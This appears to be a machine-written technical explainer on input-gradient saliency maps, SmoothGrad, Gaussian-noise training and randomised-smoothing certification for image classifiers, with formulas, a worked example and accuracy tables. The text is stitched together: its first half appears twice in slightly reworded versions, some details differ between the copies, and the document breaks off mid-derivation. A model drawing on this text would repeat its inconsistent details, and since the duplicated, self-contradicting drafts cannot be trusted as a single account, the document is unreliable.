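# How Gaussian-noise training and randomised smoothing change the input gradients and explanations of image classifiers

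## Input gradients, noise training and randomised smoothing

An image classifier turns an image's pixel values into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as gazelle, spoon or monkey. A common way to explain its decisions is to calculate how much the winning score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and to draw the results as a picture. These pictures look quite different when engineers add Gaussian noise to the training images, or when they run many noisy copies of a test image through the model and pool the outputs. Engineers usually add noise for robustness, since it can make a classifier harder to fool, and the change in the pictures is a side effect.

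### Scores, gradients and maps

A neural classifier ends in a layer that outputs one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax gives every class a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class has the largest logit and therefore the largest softmax probability.

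The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of the input image. If S_c(x) stands for the score of class c on image x, the plain gradient is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A map (also called a saliency or attribution map) displays such numbers as an image, in which brighter pixels supposedly matter more to the prediction. The numbers can be converted to brightness in different ways. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a handful of extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

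"Score" hides a choice too. Some authors differentiate the logit, others the softmax probability, and the two gradients are related by

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x)

The gradient of class c's logit shows which input changes would raise that logit, while the gradient of its probability p_c shows which changes would raise class c relative to the other classes. The probability gradient shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1, so when a model is very confident about an image, its probability gradient can be nearly zero even though its logit gradient is not.

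For an ordinary network, the plain-gradient map is usually a grainy scatter of bright dots, roughly denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, or the class score may have saturated, so that a tiny change to a feature that is important overall makes no difference. They favoured the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. They moved one image a short way towards a copy with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The change was too small for a person to see, and the model classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

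The architecture makes such behaviour unsurprising. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces. Its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, and ordinary training does nothing specific to keep the jumps small. One pixel in one image illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it, and Smilkov and colleagues called it a conjecture. It also doesn't rule out the first explanation, since a grainy map may accurately show the derivatives of a jagged function.

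Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method from Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses saturation. It follows a straight line from a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, to the image x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here i runs over the pixels. The entries sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), so the method divides the whole rise in the score among the pixels, including any part of the rise before the score levelled off. Because of the factor in front, a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, for example, the pixels of a black ball on a white background all get zero, however much the model depends on them.

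SmoothGrad addresses the fluctuation instead. It adds Gaussian noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradients:

SG_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) denotes independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, with no ground truth for comparison. The average of the gradients over the noisy copies is also the gradient of the score averaged over the same noise.

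### Adversarial examples and training with noise

Input gradients can also be used to make adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image x′ that lies within a small distance of an ordinary image x but gets a different label from the model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes one of the earliest methods for making them, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss. In the best-known case, adding an invisible amount of noise to an image of a panda makes the model label it a gibbon.

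Adversarial training is the most direct response to adversarial examples. During training, an attack algorithm searches for adversarial examples against the current network, and the training program adds them, correctly labelled, to the data. This works fairly well in practice, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that nobody can usually tell whether a given prediction is robust. A failed attack does not show that a stronger one would also fail, and stronger attacks later broke many of the published defences.

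Gaussian-noise training is simpler than adversarial training because it doesn't search for an adversarial perturbation. Each time a training image comes up, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the pixel values, keeps the label, and updates the network on the noisy copy.

This work uses high noise levels. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 makes a photograph look like bad television reception. Perturbations are measured by their ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, while the adversarial perturbations the method is meant to withstand have lengths of roughly 0.5 to 3. A length of 1 is enough to change a single pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand of them by 8 levels each. Cohen and colleagues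 offer one interpretation in which the large random perturbation overwhelms the small adversarial one.

### The vote and the certificate

Noise training alone guarantees nothing. Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee by building a new classifier on top of the trained network. Call the trained network f, the base network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when noise lands on the image:

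g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Train the base network on images with Gaussian noise of level σ.
2. At test time, make a small batch of noisy copies of the image (they used 100), run each through the base network, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
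3. Make a much larger batch of new noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them the base network assigns to the candidate.
4. Turn the count into a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share, at a chosen confidence (99.9%).
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The two batches are separate because the class that wins a sample probably benefited from chance, so its share of that same sample tends to overestimate its true probability.

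The certified radius is the ℓ2 distance within which the label of the smoothed classifier cannot change. Let pA be the vote share of the top class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.90. In practice people rarely estimate pB. The other classes together hold at most 1 − pA of the vote, so 1 − pA is a safe upper bound for the runner-up, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula collapses to

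R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.90 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At a share of one half the radius is zero, which is why the procedure abstains there. The simpler form can certify a smaller radius than the full formula. For example, if the top class has a share of 0.90 and the runner-up only 0.02, the full formula certifies 0.83 instead of 0.64.

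The proof starts from the fact that shifting the image by a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers f that give class A to a fraction pA of the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote share for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The argument holds regardless of how f works internally. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the result is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone.

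The guarantee covers the label but allows the vote share to fall considerably. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16, and a perturbation of length 1 could in the worst case reduce the vote share from 99% to about 63% without changing the label. An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certificates are sound but incomplete, so a certificate can be relied on, but the lack of one may only mean that the method could not establish robustness. With smoothing, even a certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling, at most 0.1% per image in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

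Using fewer noisy copies can shrink the certified radius considerably. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the copies vote for the same class. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on that class's probability is close to 0.99 and the certified radius is about 1.14. With only 100, the lower bound drops to about 0.91 and the radius to about 0.67. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies no more than about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

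This makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card of the time. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 validation images, which matches 110 seconds per image. Prediction without a radius is far faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. However, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000.

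### Accuracy, then and now

The usual measure of a smoothed classifier is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that it labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. Clean accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with no radius required.

The theorem holds for any base network, even one never trained on noisy images, but certified accuracy can depend heavily on noise training. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. It certified 45.4% of images at radius 0.5 with noise training and 0.2% without. Even at radius zero, the version without noise training got only 0.4% right, so the main problem is misclassification rather than certification. Noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap in pixel space, so a network fitted to the clean ones won't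 necessarily label the noisy ones correctly.

Cohen and colleagues (2019) made smoothing the first certified defence to be practical on ImageNet at a useful accuracy. Their results, from a ResNet-50 base network (a mid-sized convolutional design) and 500 test images, have since been surpassed, with the largest improvement coming from a change of base network. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took an off-the-shelf classifier with no noise training and put in front of it a diffusion model, a network that had learned to remove Gaussian noise from images. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote and the certificate work as before. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept that design and trained the classifier further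 on the images that the denoiser restores worst.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (clean accuracy in brackets) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

The clean accuracies differ along each row because larger radii need more noise, and more noise costs accuracy.

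I would not treat the difference between 74% and 71.1% as a three-point gain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is more than four points, and they used a smaller classifier.

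## Input gradients, noise training and randomised smoothing

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as gazelle, spoon or monkey. One common way to explain its decisions is to calculate how much the top score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and to show the results as a picture. These pictures look quite different when Gaussian noise is added to the training images, or when the model's outputs are pooled over many noisy copies of a test image. Engineers usually add the noise because it can make a classifier harder to fool, and the change in the pictures is a side effect.

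### Scores, gradients and maps

A neural classifier ends in a layer that outputs one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax gives every class a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and therefore the largest softmax probability.

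The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of the input image. If S_c(x) stands for the score of class c on image x, the plain gradient is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A map (also called a saliency or attribution map) displays such numbers as an image, in which brighter pixels supposedly matter more to the prediction. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps than signed ones on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

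"Score" hides a choice too. Some authors differentiate the logit, others the softmax probability, and the second gradient follows from the first:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x)

The gradient of class c's logit shows which input changes would raise that logit, while the gradient of its probability, p_c, shows which changes would raise class c relative to the other classes. The probability gradient shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1, so it can be close to zero on an image where the logit gradient is still large.

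For an ordinary network, the plain-gradient map is usually a grainy scatter of bright dots, roughly denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered several explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels. Or the class score may have saturated, so that a feature matters a great deal overall but a tiny change to it has almost no effect on the score. They favoured the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply over very small distances. They moved one image a short way towards a copy with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel. No person could see the change, and the model classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

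Such behaviour is unsurprising because most of these networks rely on ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The class score is therefore made of linear pieces. Its gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at each border, and ordinary training does nothing in particular to keep the jumps small. One pixel in one image illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it, and Smilkov and colleagues themselves called it a conjecture. The dots may also be accurate, since a jagged function has jagged derivatives and a correct map of them can look grainy.

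Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method from Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses saturation. It follows a straight line from a baseline image x′, often an all-black one, to the image x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here i runs over the pixels. The entries sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), so the method divides the whole rise in the score among the pixels, including any part that happened before the score levelled off. Because of the factor in front, a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, however much the model depends on it.

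SmoothGrad addresses the fluctuation instead. It adds Gaussian noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradients:

SG_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. The average of the gradients over the noisy copies is also the gradient of the noise-averaged score.

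### Adversarial examples and training with noise

Input gradients can also be used to create adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image x′ that lies within a small distance of an ordinary image x but gets a different label from the model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes one of the earlier methods, the fast gradient sign method, which takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. In the best-known case, adding an imperceptible amount of noise to an image of a panda makes the model label it a gibbon.

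Adversarial training is the most direct response to adversarial examples. During training, an attack algorithm searches for adversarial examples against the current network, and the training program adds them to the data with their correct labels. This works fairly well in practice, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody can usually tell whether a given prediction is robust. A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail, and stronger attacks later broke many of the published defences.

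Gaussian-noise training is simpler than adversarial training because it adds random noise instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. Each time a training image is used, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the pixel values, keeps the label, and updates the network on the noisy copy.

The noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbations at issue, measured by ℓ2 length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values). With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. The adversarial perturbations have lengths of roughly 0.5 to 3. A length of 1 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the large random perturbation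 drowns out the small adversarial one.

### The vote and the certificate

Noise training alone guarantees nothing. Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee by building a new classifier on top of the trained network. Call the trained network f, the base network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when noise lands on the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

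Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Train the base network on images with Gaussian noise of level σ.
2. At test time, make a small batch of noisy copies of the image (they used 100), run each through the base network, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Make a much larger batch of new noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them the base network assigns to the candidate.
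4. Turn the count into a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share, at a chosen confidence (99.9%).
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The two batches are separate because the most common class in a sample probably came first partly by luck, so its share of that same sample tends to overestimate its true probability.

The certified radius is the ℓ2 distance within which the label of the smoothed classifier cannot change. Let pA be the vote share of the top class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

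R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.90. In practice people rarely estimate pB. The other classes together hold 1 − pA of the vote, so 1 − pA is a safe upper bound for the runner-up, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula collapses to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

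With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.90 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At a share of one half the radius is zero, which is why the procedure abstains there. The simpler form can give a smaller radius than the full formula. If the top class has a share of 0.90 and the runner-up only 0.02, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.83 instead of 0.64.

Shifting the image by a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose we know only that f assigns class A to a fraction pA of the old cloud. The worst possible f for the new cloud is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that f, class A's vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The proof works whatever the internal structure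 of f. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the result is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger ball.

The guarantee covers only the predicted label, so the vote share behind it can still change substantially. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 lies inside the certified radius of 1.16, but in the worst case it could reduce the vote share from 99% to about 63%. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that certificates are sound, so users can trust them, but incomplete, so an image without one may still be robust. With smoothing, even an issued certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling, at most 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' main experiments.

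Sampling more noisy copies can raise the certified radius considerably. Suppose 99% of the copies vote for the same class. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is close to 0.99 and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.14. With 100 copies, the lower bound drops to about 0.91 and the radius to about 0.67. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

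This makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, which is the same rate. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

### Accuracy in 2019 and now

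The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a radius of at least r. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly, with no radius required.

The theorem holds for any base network, including one trained without noisy images, but how many images smoothing certifies can depend heavily on noise training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 with and without noise training. Smoothing certified 45.4% of images at radius 0.5 with noise training and 0.2% without it. Even at radius zero, the version without noise training managed only 0.4%, so the failure is mainly in classifying noisy images, not in certifying a radius. Noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap in pixel space, and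 a network fitted to the clean ones has no particular reason to label the noisy ones correctly.

Cohen and colleagues obtained their results with a ResNet-50 base network (a mid-sized convolutional design) and 500 test images. Those results have since been surpassed, but at the time no other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet. Changing the base network then brought a large improvement. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put a diffusion model, trained to remove Gaussian noise from images, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote and the certificate work as before. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) kept that design and trained the classifier further on images that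 had been given noise chosen to mislead it and then denoised.

| ImageNet certified accuracy (clean accuracy in brackets) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Denoiser and off-the-shelf classifier, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Denoiser and further-trained classifier, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

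Clean accuracy falls along each row because larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. The increase from 71.1% to 74% is less reliable than it looks, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, which leaves a standard error of more than four points, and used a smaller classifier than the one from 2022. Their own side-by-side test is the fairer comparison. In that test, the earlier method, with its classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0.

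Single networks without a separate denoiser can now also match methods that use one. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to give matching internal representations to clean and noisy versions of an image, then fine-tuned it on labelled noisy images. As a base network on ImageNet, it beat the 2022 denoising method by a reported 5.3% on average across radii and by up to 11.6% at the larger ones. It used about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

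Some of the newest and fastest methods change what the certificate guarantees. Lin and colleagues report 58.2% at radius 0.5 with no noise training and less than a tenth of the usual time, but they replace the vote with an approximation that treats the network as locally linear, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is. Zargarbashi and colleagues certify with a single run of the network, but they guarantee only that, on average over many future images, their method wrongly approves at most a chosen fraction, set to 5% in their ImageNet test. For any particular image, this is a weaker guarantee than the original certificate.

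### Standard network, noise-trained network, smoothed classifier

Most questions about noise and maps involve comparing three models. A standard network is a classifier trained only on clean images. A noise-trained network can have the same architecture, but it is trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At test time it runs once, on the image without added noise. A smoothed classifier runs a base network on many noisy copies of the image and combines the outputs, either by majority vote over labels or by averaging softmax probabilities. A closely related theorem covers the average.

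Comparing a standard network with a noise-trained one shows the effect of noise in training. The smoothed classifier built on the noise-trained network has the same weights, so any difference between those two comes from averaging at test time. Separating the two effects takes some care with recent systems, where the base network may be a denoiser followed by a classifier that never trained on noisy images.

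The smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A noise-trained network and the smoothed classifier built from it share every weight but are different functions. They can disagree about a clean image, and an attack that flips the single network's label may not change the smoothed classifier's vote. Other methods do certify single networks directly, but with lower accuracy. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite 35.0% at radius 0.14 on ImageNet for one of them, while smoothing with 2,000 runs per image reached 56.08% on a slightly different architecture. Training on noise does not by itself certify a network, so a map computed from one run of the base network describes an uncertified model, even when the label shown with it comes from the certified one.

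## The gradient of a smoothed classifier

The smoothed classifier's input gradient equals the average of the base network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad computes the same average, so applying it to the base network gives the plain gradient of the smoothed classifier.

### Averaging gradients and averaging scores

Let f(x) be the base network's softmax probability for one class, and let p(x) be its average over the noise:

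p(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

To find the derivative of p with respect to pixel i, raise that pixel by a small amount h and see how p changes. Write e_i for the image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The same noise applies before and after the change, so the difference of the two averages is the average of the differences:

(p(x + h e_i) − p(x)) / h = E[(f(x + ε + h e_i) − f(x + ε)) / h]

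As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes ∂p/∂x_i and the ratio inside the expectation becomes the derivative of f at the noisy image. Doing this for every pixel gives

∇p(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Taking the limit inside the expectation needs justification, because a ReLU network has kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. The kinks take up no volume in pixel space, so the noisy image lands on one with probability zero. The network's output also has a maximum rate of change, which keeps the ratios bounded as h shrinks.

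The gradient of a single ReLU unit, ReLU(w·x), jumps from zero to w when w·x becomes positive. Averaging this gradient over the noise gives w multiplied by the probability that the noisy image falls on the positive side, which equals wΦ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)). This average changes gradually from zero to w, and a larger σ makes the change more gradual. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the fact that the average is very close to the gradient of a softplus unit, a rounded version of ReLU.

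Attacks can test the identity in practice, since most of them follow gradients. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack estimated the smoothed classifier's gradient from noisy copies of each image. With one copy, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base network, but it grew stronger as they added copies, up to about 128. We would expect this if the averaged gradient is the right one for the smoothed model.

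### A worked example

Take a score that depends on two pixels:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

The gradient in x₁ is always 1, while the gradient in x₂ is 5cos(50x₂), which varies between −5 and 5. Moving x₂ by 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 255, can change its gradient from 5 to 0. A plain-gradient map can therefore show the second pixel as five times as important as the first in one image, and as irrelevant in another image that a person could barely tell apart from it.

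For Gaussian noise, the average of cos(50(x₂ + ε₂)) is cos(50x₂) multiplied by exp(−(50σ)²/2). At σ = 0.1, that factor is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The smoothed score's gradient in x₂ therefore varies only between about −0.00002 and 0.00002, while its gradient in x₁ is still 1, so the score is practically x₁ alone.

So the SmoothGrad map is right about the smoothed score, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know about f itself. Changing x₂ by 8 brightness levels can still move f by 0.1, and an attacker on the base network could use that. Which pixel matters more depends on the size of the change, because no change to x₂ can move f by more than 0.2, while taking x₁ from black to white moves it by 1.

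The identity also applies to an average over infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the sampling error on the x₂ gradient in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the size of the true x₁ gradient. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 5,000 copies.

### When the identity fails

A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a particular smoothed classifier only if it uses the same σ and the same score as that classifier, and averages signed gradients. In practice, SmoothGrad maps often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

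SmoothGrad and randomised smoothing usually use different noise levels. Smilkov and colleagues' preferred range for SmoothGrad corresponds to σ between 0.1 and 0.2 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, while Salman and colleagues certified their ImageNet models at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A SmoothGrad map made at 0.15 is the gradient of the classifier smoothed at 0.15, not of the one certified at 0.5, even if both use the same base network.

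Averaging logits also gives the gradient of a different function. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and A's logit is 1 higher than B's on three quarters of the noisy copies but 5 lower on the rest. The average difference is −0.5, so the averaged logits favour B. But A has an average softmax probability of 0.55 and wins 75% of the votes, so a gradient map of the averaged logits would explain a model that predicts B when the smoothed classifier predicts A.

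Taking logarithms before averaging causes a similar problem. The gradient of log p(x) is ∇p(x)/p(x), which gives the same map as ∇p(x) up to scale. The average of the gradients of log f gives a different map, because the logarithm puts great weight on the copies on which the class has a tiny probability. Salman and colleagues call this distinction crucial in practice. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks based on the average of the logarithms and found them ineffective.

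Smoothing works by cancelling derivatives of opposite sign. If a derivative is 5 on half the noisy copies and −5 on the other half, its average is 0, but the average of its absolute value is 5. Taking absolute values or squaring before averaging therefore prevents the cancellation, while taking absolute values after averaging only changes how the map looks. In the worked example at σ = 0.1, the average absolute gradient in x₂ is about 3.2. The table shows the signed and squared versions at x₂ = 0, where the sine wave is steepest.

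| σ | Average gradient, x₁ | Average gradient, x₂ | Average squared gradient, x₁ | Average squared gradient, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 20.1 |
| 0.036 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00002 | 1 | 12.5 |

At σ = 0.1, the squared map ranks x₂ far above x₁, although the smoothed score hardly depends on x₂ at all.

An average of squares is the square of the average plus the variance, so a squared map combines the square of the smoothed classifier's gradient with the variance of the base network's gradient across the noisy copies. VarGrad, a related method, displays only the variance. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at the image itself. In the example, VarGrad gives x₁ a value of exactly zero because the slope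 along x₁ never varies.

There is still a case for squaring the gradients before averaging them, because signed gradients can cancel. If a pixel already has the brightness that suits the class best, and the score falls equally whether the pixel gets lighter or darker, the gradients on the two sides cancel and the pixel gets zero. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, object to signed averages for this reason, since they want an attribution to reflect a pixel's total contribution. That aim is reasonable, but the average of the squared gradients is no longer the gradient of the smoothed classifier.

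Seo and colleagues also claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand it as a Taylor series and get the plain gradient plus higher derivatives weighted by powers of σ, with no term that they can identify as smoothing. I think the series itself is the smoothing. In the worked example it multiplies the x₂ gradient by

1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5 + …

The terms grow to about 30,000 before they shrink, and none of them resembles smoothing on its own, but their sum is exp(−12.5), which removes the oscillation. The expansion also needs a function with many derivatives. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the second and higher derivatives of a logit are all zero, so a series taken at the image misses the jumps in gradient between pieces. Seo and colleagues defend the expansion by citing proofs that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but these proofs do not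 make a ReLU network itself smooth.

The identity fails completely for hard votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the averaged probability and the vote with the same formula, except that the vote replaces softmax with a function that outputs 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. This output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero on practically every noisy copy, and the average of those gradients is zero too. But the vote share can still change, because moving the image can carry some of its noisy copies across a decision boundary. The earlier argument fails because the output jumps at the boundary, where the ratios grow without limit as h shrinks. It is therefore not enough for f to be bounded, which is the only condition in the version of the identity that *Robust Models Are More Interpretable* quotes.

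### A form that needs no derivative of f

A second formula for the gradient covers hard votes as well. Write t = x + ε for the noisy image. The averaged score is then an integral over all possible noisy images,

p(x) = ∫ f(t) q(t − x) dt

where q is the density of the noise. The image x now appears only inside q, so there is no need to differentiate f. For a Gaussian, the derivative of q(t − x) with respect to x is q(t − x) multiplied by (t − x)/σ². Since t − x is the noise ε, the result is

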